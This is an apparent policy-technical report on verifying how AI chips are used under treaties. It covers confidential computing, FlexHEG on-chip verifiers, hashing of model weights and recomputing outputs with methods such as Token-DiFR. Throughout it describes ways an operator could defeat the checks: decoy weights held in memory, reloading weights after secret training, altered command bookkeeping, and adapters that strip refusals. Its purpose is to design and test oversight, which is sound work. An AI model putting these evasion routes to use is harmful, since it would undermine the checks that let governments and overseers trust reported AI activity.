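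NVIDIA's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, puts 72 AI chips and 36 CPUs in a rack. VentureBeat calls it the first platform to provide confidential computing across a whole rack and reports that it encrypts every connection among these processors. NVIDIA says the system is in full production. Yin and Wang tested nothing newer than Blackwell, so their results can't confirm that the earlier gap has closed. Even if it has, 10,000 chips would fill about 139 of these racks, and a verifier would still need evidence about the connections between racks.

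Confidential computing also slows the chips' work, though the arithmetic is almost unaffected. In Yin and Wang's tests, large matrix multiplications ran at 99.8 percent of normal speed, but throughput when serving language models fell by 13 to 27 percent. Each transfer between the virtual machine and the chip has to go through an encrypted staging area, which adds a fixed delay of roughly 330 microseconds, and serving software makes many small transfers. With one model, throughput fell from 4,522 to 3,550 tokens a second. Changing one scheduling setting raised it to 4,104, still 9 percent below normal. These are single runs on borrowed hardware, but they suggest that the company's engineers could recover much of the loss.

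Gu and colleagues found a different problem in the same channel. The driver encrypts the content of its control commands to the chip but leaves some of the bookkeeping data sent with them exposed. Anyone who controls the server could alter that data to repeat, reorder or drop commands. A log kept by the virtual machine might therefore differ from what the chip did, which is a reason to keep the log on the chip.

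### What an on-chip verifier would add

The simplest addition would be a set of protected counters. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the H100 already counts its operations, memory accesses and link traffic. But its engineers meant these counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for checking someone who wants to cheat. A protected counter would only go up, and the chip would include its value in the signed report. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the count would rise by about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. The count would show whether a supposedly idle chip had been working, but not what it had worked on.

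An activity log would record a chip's work kernel by kernel. A kernel is a small program that does something like one matrix multiplication. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that a chip runs ten kernels a second and that describing each one takes a kilobyte. The log would then grow by 864 megabytes a day for one chip and 8.6 terabytes a day for the company's 10,000 chips.

Their rate looks far too low for some work. In one of Yin and Wang's speed tests, a B300 carried out 96,000 matrix multiplications in about seven seconds, or nearly 14,000 a second. Logging each one separately at a kilobyte apiece would produce more than a terabyte a day from a single chip. The chip was repeating a prepared sequence, which could be logged once with a count of repetitions. But the size of a practical log depends on how well the work compresses, and an operator who is hiding something has no reason to make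 its work easy to compress.

A third addition would be snapshots. At random moments, the on-chip verifier would hash the chip's memory, including the weights, and store the hash as a commitment. If auditors later asked about a snapshot, the operator would have to produce the data that was hashed, along with the code and inputs that changed the weights from one snapshot to the next.

All these records contain information the company would like to keep secret. An on-chip verifier could protect it by applying the rule locally. Suppose the rule forbids changing the weights. The device compares its snapshots, finds them identical, and signs a statement containing the word "compliant", the period covered, the verifier's nonce and a hash of the program that made the comparison. The rival government learns nothing about the weights. Both sides can read the program in advance, and the rival government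 can use the hash to check that the device ran the program they agreed on.

That works for rules that a short program can express. For a rule such as "no reinforcement learning", somebody has to write a program that recognizes reinforcement learning. The program could look for typical patterns in ordinary workloads, which would require nothing from developers. Petrie and Aarne expect this to produce both false alarms and misses, and warn that an operator who doesn't mind getting caught could keep adjusting a forbidden job until it passed. After a false alarm, the company might have to reveal its real work to clear itself, unless it could reproduce the alarm with a harmless example.

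The approach they favor for a large research effort requires more of the developer, whose software would declare each operation as the chip performs it. The on-chip verifier would repeat a random part of the calculation to check the declaration. The verified operations would form a graph showing how each piece of data came from earlier ones. A program could search this graph for signs of training more reliably than it could search for patterns. Petrie and Aarne think this approach still needs significant research before anyone can deploy it.

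### The FlexHEG design

The most detailed plan for an on-chip verifier is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) develops it from a concept by co-author David "davidad" Dalrymple. It combines a guarantee processor, which checks that the rules are followed, with a secure enclosure that protects the processor and the AI chip from interference.

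The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer with its own keys, clock and storage. Its designers want it to be open source, so that experts from every country involved can inspect the design for backdoors and compare randomly chosen samples with the published plans. It can be much slower than the chip it monitors. Petrie and Aarne suggest about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell chip, which would be enough to recheck the work of any one of that chip's 192 similar processing units.

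What a monitoring device can check depends on which data it receives. A device in a spare server slot could read the chip's memory, but the data would pass through other components, where a skilled operator might falsify them. A stronger version, called an interlock, sits on the only path by which data and instructions reach the chip. It observes everything that goes in and out, so it doesn't need to see inside the chip. It also encrypts outgoing data so that only approved chips can read them, and can therefore identify exactly which chips are working together.

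An interlock has to encrypt data fast enough to keep up with the chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all NVLink traffic on an H100 would take the equivalent of about 3 percent of the chip's computing power, and encrypting everything that moves to and from its memory would take about 11 percent. Dedicated circuits could do the encryption, but Ansari notes that nobody has published how much routing all of a chip's data through a guarantee processor would slow the chip.

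If this worked, interlocks could count the operations in a training run spread over many chips. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends the new result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would reach 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own operations twice. The FlexHEG scheme avoids this by attaching to every message a list with a separate entry for each chip that contributed. When a chip receives a higher value for an entry, it replaces the old value. A ends up with 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A list of a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

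The obvious way to cheat is to save a half-trained model, restart the chips, and load the model as if it were outside data that took no operations to produce. The interlock could require an auditor's signed explanation for outside data, or admit the data only after a long delay. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay between runs, reaching 10²⁷ operations this way would take more than two years.

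The enclosure may surround a single chip, a tray of several chips, or a whole rack. One design embeds a mesh of fine wires in the walls. Drilling through a wall changes the mesh's electrical properties and triggers a response, which can include erasing the keys. Cooling complicates the design, because a chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through walls built to keep tools out. Large enclosures are easier to fit around existing equipment, but an enclosure with more chips will need to be opened for repairs sooner.

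Governments would also need a way to change the rules without giving any one of them control. The guarantee processor would accept an update only if enough members of a fixed group had signed it. If four of five governments had to sign, no single government could impose or block a rule. Small adjustments within an agreed range might need only three signatures. An update could also change whose signatures count, so the first version of the rules would need particular care.

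### Reporting on work and refusing to run it

A FlexHEG device can be set up only to report. The chip then runs whatever the operator wants, and the guarantee processor signs statements about that work. The device can also be set up to block forbidden work, for instance by halting a training run when it reaches a limit.

Reporting is easier to build. The operator can install new rules at any time, because each signed statement identifies the rules the device applied. Inspectors only need to be able to tell afterwards if somebody has tampered with the enclosure. The weakness is that a report may come too late. At the rate used earlier, the company's 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about three days, so a weekly report might reveal a forbidden model only after the company had finished training it.

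Blocking avoids that delay, but the hardware has to do more. An operator could refuse to install a new rule, so Petrie and Aarne would have the chip stop working unless it regularly received a license specifying the oldest acceptable version of the rules. A three-month license would let the operator put off a new rule for up to three months. The enclosure would also have to disable the chip before an attacker could remove the guarantee processor. A false alarm would do more harm than in a reporting system, because it could cut off the company's customers instead of leading to an inquiry.

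Whoever controls the licenses can switch off the chips. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system could be abused, and propose requiring several major states to approve every rule. Baker and colleagues also want several parties to approve any enforcement action. A permanent guarantee that the chips may do certain work would reassure their owners, but nobody could then fix a security hole in the guarantee without the owners' cooperation.

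Petrie and colleagues think blocking is mainly useful for commitments about the future. A government could promise not to exceed a limit next year, and other countries wouldn't have to rely on its goodwill. But a country that makes its own chips could still break the promise by starting to produce them without the device. Frequent reports would be enough to check the company's claim that its chips only serve an approved model, if the rival government could respond quickly to a bad report. Reporting is therefore a more plausible starting point than blocking for two countries that would be reluctant to let each other switch off their data centers.

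### Existing chips, added devices and new chips

On-chip checks could use chips already sold, a device added to existing servers, or newly designed chips. The times in the table are Petrie and Aarne's estimates. They expected either a firmware update or an added device to take two to four years if integration proved straightforward.

| Starting point | Whose help it needs | Main strength | Main weakness | Estimated time |
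|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips already sold | None for software; the manufacturer for firmware | Available soonest | Security not designed for an operator with unlimited physical access | Basic attestation now; 2–4 years for FlexHEG functions in firmware |
| Added device | Data center operators, and often the chipmaker | Fits several kinds of chip, including installed ones | Easier to disconnect or supply with false data | 2–4 years |
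| New chips | The chipmaker | Best access to data and hardest to remove | Doesn't cover older chips | 3.7–7.9 years until older chips no longer matter for frontier development |

New firmware could let existing chips do more than the current attestation feature allows. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each NVIDIA AI chip contains 10 to 40 small control processors, including one with access to everything on the chip. NVIDIA could in principle turn one of these into a guarantee processor. No one else could, because secure boot rejects firmware that NVIDIA hasn't signed. Outside auditors would also find it harder to check a processor inside a proprietary chip than a separate one with a published design.

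Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the most promising place for an added device. It handles the traffic between servers, it often already contains a programmable processor, and a data center can replace it with one from another company. But chips in the same server or rack can exchange data over NVLink without using the network card, so the device would also have to read their memory. NVIDIA's confidential computing currently blocks third-party devices from reading that memory, so NVIDIA would probably have to change its design before today's attestation could be combined with an added memory reader.

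New chips would avoid these conflicts. Ansari describes one proposal, also by Petrie, that would scatter up to 10,000 small security blocks across a chip. Each block would stop essential circuits once a licensed allowance of computation ran out. A block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about half a percent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Thousands of blocks would be harder to remove than one processor, but no shared enclosure would protect them.

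The estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years for new chips is counted from when the manufacturer begins work on the hardware. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years until the older generation is no longer useful for frontier development. Ansari cites a longer estimate of 5.5 to eight years, with 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment.

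By these estimates, the designers' goal of having FlexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027 was achievable only with firmware or added devices, and only if these proved easy to integrate. Even if chipmakers had started in April 2025, the date of Petrie and Aarne's report, the most optimistic estimate would have had new chips ready at the end of 2028.

Petrie and Aarne outline an effort to develop a version that works with leading AI chips. It would cost $10 million to $100 million, which is modest by the industry's standards. Their estimates for the separate projects add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, including 10 to 40 to design the guarantee processor. The total doesn't include integrating the parts and testing them against attackers, and they consider integration the main uncertainty.

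Ansari places on-chip metering third on a four-level scale from deployable to speculative, meaning it is technically plausible but still needs research, and cites an earlier assessment that found no working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne do mention a FlexHEG prototype, but it measures only a chip's power consumption, far less than their full design would do. Baker and colleagues add two unsolved problems that a better processor wouldn't fix: confirming that a manufactured chip matches its published design, and recognizing a workload from its code when the operator has deliberately obscured it.

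Until then, an international check would have to make do with confidential computing on existing chips. Petrie and Aarne think this could be enough for domestic regulation, where a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to defeat the checks. Between rival states, they would use it only as a stopgap, supported by tamper-evident seals, additional sensors and intelligence agencies looking for attempts to get around the checks.

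## Confirming a model by its stored weights

A verifier can try the most direct test of which model is running by using confidential computing on existing chips. Software in the protected environment hashes the weights as it loads them, and the signed report includes the hash. The verifier then looks up the hash on a list of approved models. The rival government could do this for the company's 10,000 chips without seeing the weights.

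Ordinary attestation measures the software a machine starts with, so it doesn't cover the weights, which a server loads from disk afterwards. Tinfoil, a company that serves AI models in protected hardware, describes a solution in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* (2026). It computes the hash of the right weights in advance and puts it in the virtual machine's startup settings, which the attestation report covers. The operating system then checks every piece of the weights against that hash as it reads them, and returns an error if a single bit differs. A verifier who finds the expected settings in the report knows which weights the machine can load from that disk.

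### A hash tree for a model on several chips

Rehashing a file of several hundred gigabytes to check each piece would take too long, so Tinfoil uses a hash tree (or Merkle tree). Software cuts the file into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes those hashes together in groups until only one, the root, remains. Changing any block changes the root, but checking one block requires only a few of the other hashes. The method also suits a model spread over several chips, because each chip can hash its own part.

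Suppose four chips each hold a quarter of a model, and the hashes of the quarters are 12, 45, 20 and 31. A toy rule combines two hashes by doubling the first, adding three times the second, and keeping the remainder after dividing by 97. The first pair gives 62 and the second gives 36. Combining these gives a root of 38, the number on the approval list. If the third chip loads altered weights with a hash of 25, the second pair gives 46 and the root becomes 68. To check the third chip alone, the verifier needs that chip's hash, the fourth chip's hash of 31, and the first pair's combined hash of 62. Anyone could find other numbers that lead to 38 under this toy rule, so real hash trees use functions such as SHA-256.

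The 400-gigabyte model would fit on eight H100s, with 50 gigabytes of weights on each. The company's 10,000 chips could therefore hold 1,250 copies, and every copy should give the same root. The model divides into about 98 million blocks of 4 kilobytes. Each block needs a 32-byte hash, 1/128 of the block's size, which is why Tinfoil's trees add only about 0.8 percent to the storage.

An operator's serving software may give each chip a few whole layers or a slice of every layer, and it may rearrange the numbers for speed, so the hashes of the parts can differ even when the weights are the same. The approval list would need a tree for each permitted layout, or the on-chip verifier would have to put the numbers back into a standard order before hashing them. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) provides a hash for each layer as well as one for the whole model. An auditor can use the layer hashes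 to confirm that fine-tuning changed only the intended layers.

### Between loading and use

Tinfoil's check ends when the weights reach the chip's memory. If somebody alters them there, the chip will compute with weights that differ from the ones in the report. A cheating operator might also leave the approved model untouched in memory to pass every check, while running a different model on the chip to answer users.

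A sealed program like the one described earlier, which can load only listed weights, would rule out the decoy if it answered users only with those weights. The rival government would need more than the program's hash to trust it. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the hash has to match audited source code that others can compile to the same result. Baker and colleagues list a related open problem, how to confirm where the model and its data are in a chip's memory when the operator tries to disguise its work.

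Some devices can also sign a statement about the calculation itself. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) describes a proof of execution, in which the device certifies that a particular function ran to completion on a given input and produced a given output.

The memory must also be out of the operator's reach, and NVIDIA's confidential computing can't guarantee that against someone who opens the chip package. *SILK* (2026), a proposed design for AI accelerators, would check the weights every time the chip reads them from memory. It added 0.41 percent to the execution time of a model with half a billion weights, compared with 1.95 percent for a rival scheme. It needs additional circuits, so it would require new chips.

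On existing chips, software could hash the weights again at intervals. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) reports that an ordinary processor can take several minutes to hash a 100-gigabyte model, and that moving the data between the processor and the AI chip creates another opportunity to alter the weights. Spoczynski and Melara therefore hash the weights on the AI chip, as do Gan and Ghodsi, who measured hashing up to 269 times as fast as on their ordinary processor. Spoczynski and Melara claim a delay of less than a millisecond per gigabyte. At that rate, a chip could hash its 50 gigabytes in under 0.05 seconds, and repeating this every minute would take less than a thousandth of its time.

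Neither design is ready for use against an operator who wants to cheat. *Sentry* protects honest users from tampered downloads, but it depends on the honesty of whoever runs the check. The framework from Spoczynski and Melara can't yet attest its results in hardware. They were relying on a newer Intel feature, TDX Connect, to extend the protected environment to the AI chip.

Checking only part of the model each time takes less computation. *AttestLLM* (2025), a system for models that run on users' own devices, tests a few randomly chosen layers each time the model has generated a set number of tokens. It stops the model if a response doesn't arrive in time. Suppose somebody has altered one of a model's 80 layers and each check covers four. A single check has a 5 percent chance of including the altered layer, but 60 checks have about a 95 percent chance of catching it. Ordinary training changes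 every layer, so the first check would reveal it.

### What an unchanged hash shows about training

Repeated hashes also help check the company's second claim, that its chips do no training. Each step of the optimizer usually changes a large share of a model's weights. If a chip's weights have the same hash at 9:00 and 9:01, either nobody trained that copy in between, or the company trained it and then reloaded the original weights. Short, unpredictable intervals between hashes leave little time to do useful training and reload the original.

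This evidence covers only the memory that the verifier hashed. Each of the eight chips has about 30 gigabytes left over, which normally holds the stored results of users' conversations but could be used to train a smaller model or an adapter. A neighboring chip could also be training another copy of the approved model.

A changed hash doesn't prove that training took place, either, since the company may have stored the same model with fewer digits per weight.

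### What counts as the same model

Operators save memory and increase speed by storing weights with fewer digits, which is called quantization. If an operator rounds a weight of 0.7316 to 0.75, and billions of others in the same way, the model's answers usually change little, but its hash changes completely.

Storing weights at lower precision can still change a model's answers enough to matter. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, with 4 bits and with 16 bits per weight. On a broad knowledge test, the 4-bit copy answered 51.4 percent of the questions correctly and the 16-bit copy 58.9 percent. Their rates of toxic output were closer, at 2.4 and 2.6 percent. The two setups differed in how much text the model could take in, so precision may not explain the whole gap in knowledge scores. But a regulator who had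 evaluated only the 16-bit copy couldn't assume that the results applied to the 4-bit copy.

A trained adapter can be stored separately from a model's weights or merged into them, and this choice affects the hash. In the one-weight model with *w* = 2, suppose the adapter adds 0.18. If the company keeps the adapter separate, the hash of *w* still matches the approval list, but if it merges the two, the weight becomes 2.18 and the hash no longer matches. A verifier that hashes only the base weights would therefore accept the first version and reject the second, although both predict 6.54 for an input of 3. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) avoids this problem by hashing the base model together with its adapter.

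Other changes affect a model's behavior without altering its weights. A system prompt, the instructions an operator places before each user's request, can make a model more or less willing to help with something dangerous. A model that could only give advice may be able to search the web or run programs once it has access to tools.

Whether an identity rule should cover such changes depends on its purpose. A treaty meant to prevent the training of more powerful models can probably ignore system prompts. But if regulators approved a model because it refused dangerous requests with certain instructions and filters in place, their approval covered those instructions and filters too. Petrie and colleagues treat the presence of agreed safeguards as a separate claim that a verifier could check. Duddu and He built a system whose attestation includes the system prompt separately from the weights,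 so a verifier could require a specific prompt or specific weights without requiring both.

### What an approval list could contain

A workable list would need more than one hash for each model.

| Change | Effect on the hash of the base weights | What the list could record |
|---|---|---|
| Different division among chips | Root may change | A hash tree for each permitted layout |
| Fewer bits per weight | Changes | The copy's hash, with proof of how somebody made it |
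| Separate adapter | None | Permitted pairs of base model and adapter |
| Merged adapter | Changes | The merged hash, with proof of which adapter it contains |
| Further training of the base weights | Changes | A new entry after a new evaluation |
| Different system prompt or tools | None | Hashes of permitted configurations, if the rule covers them |

The software industry already has a suitable format. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard in which one signature covers a list of hashes for the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which turns text into tokens. NVIDIA signs every model in its NGC catalog this way, according to its *Model Signature Verification*. A draft internet standard by Sharif provides for signatures on both full-precision and quantized weights. In these schemes the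 publisher signs the model, but the governments would sign the entries in an approval list.

Verifiers wouldn't have to examine every quantized copy from scratch. In the scheme from Schnabl and colleagues, a protected environment receives the full model, makes the smaller copy, hashes both and signs a statement linking the two hashes. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) produces similar statements for fine-tuning, identifying the original model, the training data and the settings. With Llama-3.1-8B, making a quantized copy took 813 seconds with certification and 774 without. Certifying a fine-tuning run added about 2 percent at most.

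Such a statement proves how somebody made a variant, but the governments would still have to decide which variants to allow. If they allowed any adapter, the company could use one to remove the model's refusals, and the resulting variant would still be on the list.

Both governments also need to use the same list. Tinfoil's *attestation architecture* describes a public log of the fingerprints of each software release. The company can add entries to the log but can't remove them. A similar log for approved models would let each government see every change. Devices would have to check the log regularly, because a device with an old copy might keep accepting a model after the governments had withdrawn approval. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) makes a similar point about the reference list that its own checks rely on.

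### Systems that attest a model's identity

If a model's weights are secret, a government can't tell from their hash whether the model passed the agreed tests. Schnabl and colleagues solve this by running the tests in a protected environment, which signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the tests to the result. When the model later answers a user, the server signs another statement linking the prompt and reply to the same model and its test result.

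The prototype ran on ordinary processors and generated 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an unprotected AI chip. Most of the slowdown came from the processors, and the protection only about halved the speed.

Chantasantitam and colleagues used an H100 with confidential computing switched on. Certifying Llama-3.1-8B's answer to a single prompt raised the total time from about 15 seconds to 43, including 27 seconds of hashing. Most of the hashing time presumably went to the model's 15 gigabytes of weights, since a prompt and its answer are tiny in comparison. For a session of 50 prompts, hashing took 28 seconds, and the total time rose 13 percent, from 227 seconds to 256. Duddu and He hash the model once at startup and reuse the result, which saves most of the hashing time but relies on nobody altering the memory afterwards.

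Tinfoil makes the same trade-off. In its own tests, the checks made loading a model from a fast disk take about 80 percent longer but did not slow inference. Tinfoil (2026) reported in June on a much larger trial by Pour Demain, an AI policy nonprofit. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion weights, on eight H200 chips in protected mode and measured an overhead of 33 to 38 percent. That figure includes the overhead from tools for inspecting the model's internal calculations, and Tinfoil calls it higher than usual for confidential computing.

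Commercial services can also check a model's environment for their customers. Cohere's *verifying deployment* describes a green shield that customers can click to see the results. Cohere warns that this display doesn't prove which environment served a particular request, because it isn't tied to the customer's connection. The rival government would have the same problem with a dashboard run by the company. It would need signed evidence attached to the replies, such as the receipts in *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026), which include the model's identifier and hashes of the request and output.

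The company's case would be harder than any of these trials. PAL\*M excludes physical attacks on the hardware and assumes that the model fits in one chip's memory. The rival government would need matching roots from 1,250 groups of eight chips, all in a building the company controls.

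## Confirming a model by re-running its outputs

If the rival government doubts what the company's chips report about their own memory, it can test their output instead, using a method called recomputation. The same model, given the same prompt and the same random numbers, should produce the same reply on another computer. The government can take a sample of the replies that users received, run the approved model with the same inputs on hardware it trusts, and compare the results. Recomputation needs no new circuits in the chips, and keeping a decoy copy of the approved model in memory doesn't help a cheating operator.

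### From commitment to comparison

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, using numbers that software generates from a seed. The same seed always produces the same numbers, so the company records the seed for each request, along with the prompt, the reply and the model it used. It sends the government a commitment to these records, as with the hourly logs described earlier, before the government picks which ones to check.

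The company could try to leave a conversation out of the records. The design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* makes this harder by hashing and timestamping all data that enter or leave the data center. The work the company declares must later account for all of that data.

Neither side can run the check on its own computers, because the government would get the company's weights and its users' prompts, and the company could fake the result. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes re-running the sample on computers with no outside connection. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes how this would work. The company keeps the readable records and enters the requested ones into the sealed environment, which releases only an answer in an agreed format. The government has to be sure the answer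 is accurate, and the company has to be sure nothing else gets out. The design relies on repeated calculations, cross-checks and physical monitoring, so the two sides don't need a chip they both trust.

The sample can be small. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the government checks *k* of them, its chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) considers a sample of 3,200 recorded conversations averaging 6,000 tokens. If one record in a thousand is false, the sample has a 96 percent chance of including at least one false record, whether the company has a million records or a billion. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, re-running the sample takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. At the rate used earlier, a single H100 could do that many operations in less than three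 hours, although the model would need several chips to fit.

The 96 percent figure holds only if the false records are scattered across batches. Cankaya samples 50 batches, each with 64 conversations that a chip processed together. If the company falsified every record in one batch out of a thousand, the sample would include a falsified batch only about 5 percent of the time. The government would do better to draw single conversations from many batches, though this takes more computation if each re-run has to recreate a whole batch.

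### Why the same calculation gives different numbers

Chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a chip that keeps three significant digits might have to add 100 and four 0.4s. If it starts with 100, adding the first 0.4 gives 100.4, which it rounds back to 100. The same happens with the other three, so the total is 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1.6, and adding 100 gives 101.6, which it rounds to 102. If this total is a model's score for answering "yes", and the score for "no" is 101, the model answers "no" with the first order and "yes" with the second.

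AI chips often store numbers in a format called bf16, which keeps only two to three significant digits. They do many sums at higher precision but round the results before storing them. To save time, a chip splits a long sum among parallel units and combines the partial totals. How it splits the sum depends on the type of chip, the software version, the number of chips sharing the model, and the batch size (the number of requests it processes together). In a busy service, the batch size changes from moment to moment.

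*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the company Thinking Machines gave a model with 235 billion weights the same prompt 1,000 times. The model produced 80 different replies, even though the experimenters had switched off random choice.

Once one token differs, the model continues from different text, and the rest of the reply may have nothing in common with the original. To avoid this, a verifier can feed the model the prompt and the company's reply, then check at each position whether the model would have chosen the company's token. The chip can process these tokens in parallel, as in prefill. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput at three to five times that of generation.

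### Making the re-run exact

One way to avoid rounding differences is to add everything in the same order in the re-run as in the original. Alves and colleagues, who work on the commercial system EigenAI, fix the type of chip, the software versions and the order of every sum. They processed 1,000 prompts on two H100 machines, and across 10,000 runs the hashes of the scores and tokens always matched. Results from an H100 and an older A100 never matched exactly, although the scores differed by only about 10⁻⁷. Faulty memory also caused mismatches during testing until the engineers turned on error correction, and under a treaty such a fault could be mistaken for cheating.

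Estimates of the slowdown vary. Alves and colleagues report that their matrix multiplication code runs at 95 to 98 percent of the speed of NVIDIA's standard library. Cankaya cites a loss of about 20 percent for Thinking Machines' code, which makes results independent of batch size, and a claim by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that its own version loses very little speed. All three estimates come from the software's own developers.

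EigenAI requires operators to put down a deposit, which they lose if someone challenges a result and the re-run doesn't match it. This may deter a business, but a government that wants a forbidden model badly enough would accept the loss.

Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, leaves the serving software as it is and records whatever determines the order in which numbers are added. In tests with two widely used programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, repeated runs were identical to the last bit if the chip type, software, number format and the way the work was split among chips stayed the same. Two cards of the same type from different cloud companies also gave identical results. The exceptions came from certain routines for compressed weights, in which parallel units add to the same total in whatever order they finish.

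The company would have to record the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the model, the software (including any code of its own), and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes often, and recording it adds one whole number per step. In Cankaya's tests, the contents of the other conversations in a batch made no difference, so the government could replace them with dummy text instead of reading more users' prompts. That may not work for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks. Karvonen and colleagues note that the choice of sub-networks in these models can depend on the rest of the batch.

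The government may not want to rely on NVIDIA chips for its re-run. Cankaya wrote a program for this case that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the rounding of several types of NVIDIA chip. In a test on part of a small model with 4 billion weights, all 71 million intermediate values matched those from the real chip. The program doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which most leading developers use. Cankaya estimates that re-checking the sample of 3,200 conversations every day would take at least 30 server processors.

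An exact re-run can also give evidence of some hidden work. If the company secretly adds a request to a batch, the larger batch may change the last digits of the other replies. If it does, a re-run at the declared batch size won't match them. This doesn't always work, because some batch sizes produce the same rounding. In Cankaya's tests of prefill, the differences disappeared for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. Software that makes results independent of batch size removes this evidence, so Cankaya suggests that a verifier might require operators not to use it.

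Exact re-runs are more practical under a treaty than for a cloud customer. Two governments can agree that the company must provide its software and settings for re-runs in a sealed environment, but a customer usually doesn't know the batch size or the type of chip.

### Token-DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues test whether differences between the original output and the re-run are larger than rounding would explain. Their main method, Token-DiFR ("token divergence from reference"), requires no changes to standard serving software, but the verifier must know the random seed and the procedure for choosing tokens.

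For each possible next token *i*, the model calculates a score ℓᵢ. The serving software uses the seed to draw a random number *u*ᵢ between 0 and 1, converts it into noise *g*ᵢ = −ln(−ln *u*ᵢ), and adds the noise to the score:

*z*ᵢ = ℓᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ.

It then picks the token with the highest total. The temperature, *T*, controls how random the choice is. This procedure, the Gumbel-max trick, picks each token with exactly the probability that the model gives it at that temperature. The government can reproduce the noise from the seed, so only small differences in the scores remain.

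Suppose the scores are 5.0 for "blue", 4.2 for "grey" and 3.0 for "green". The temperature is 1, and the seed gives noise of 0.1, 1.2 and 0.5. The totals are 5.1, 5.4 and 3.5, so the next token should be "grey". The company's token is penalized by the gap between its total and the highest one, so "grey" gets 0, "blue" gets 0.3 and "green" gets 1.9. Rounding can reverse the order of two tokens that are almost tied, but the penalty is then close to zero. Capping the penalty keeps a rare outlier from dominating the result, and a token that the agreed settings would have ruled out gets the maximum penalty.

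A single token is weak evidence, so the verifier averages the penalties over a large group of tokens and flags the whole group if the average is above a threshold. It sets the threshold by measuring the averages from honest runs on trusted hardware. Karvonen and colleagues mostly evaluated the method at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, which means the verifier would flag one in a hundred groups from an honest operator.

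They tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights on 2,000 prompts, using A100 and H200 chips, and deliberately departed from the declared settings in several ways. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. Each figure is the probability that a group of tokens from the altered setup gets a higher average penalty than a group from an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

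| Departure from the declared settings | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights stored with 4 bits instead of 16 | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored results for earlier tokens cut to 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.702 | 0.769 |

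These figures include thresholds that would flag many honest groups. Counting only thresholds with false-alarm rates of up to 1 percent lowers the result for 4-bit weights at 300 tokens from 0.999 to 0.977, and a near-perfect result then takes about 1,000 tokens. The change in temperature is undetectable at those rates even with 10,000 tokens. The main reason is that the honest runs came from different types of chip, which made their penalties vary more. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the operator, which a treaty could require, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect all of these changes.

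The method needs so many tokens because one next token is often far more likely than any other. With the wrong seed, 85 percent of Qwen3-30B-A3B's tokens still matched, and with 4-bit weights, 93 percent did. The honest runs with the same serving software matched on 97 to 100 percent of tokens.

An average can also miss rare changes. In another test, for one in every hundred output tokens, the software ignored the model's scores and chose at random between the two most likely tokens. The average penalty didn't detect this in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but a measure that counted only the largest penalties did within 10,000 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using several measures at once.

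These changes are all small variations on one model, and replies from an unrelated model would probably stand out much sooner. A lightly fine-tuned copy of the approved model is more worrying because it could give almost the same replies to ordinary questions and differ only on dangerous ones, and a random sample might contain very few dangerous questions.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried the method on five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B. They set the temperature to zero, which switches off random choice and makes seeds unnecessary. Two services gave results consistent with the number formats they advertised. The other three differed more from the reference, but two of them used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explained much of the gap. A high penalty therefore shows that the setup differs from the reference, but the verifier still has to find out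 how. A dishonest service could also defeat checks at temperature zero by running the right model only for those requests.

Many operators speed up inference with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested Token-DiFR with speculative decoding, but they expect it to work if the operator also records how each token was generated.

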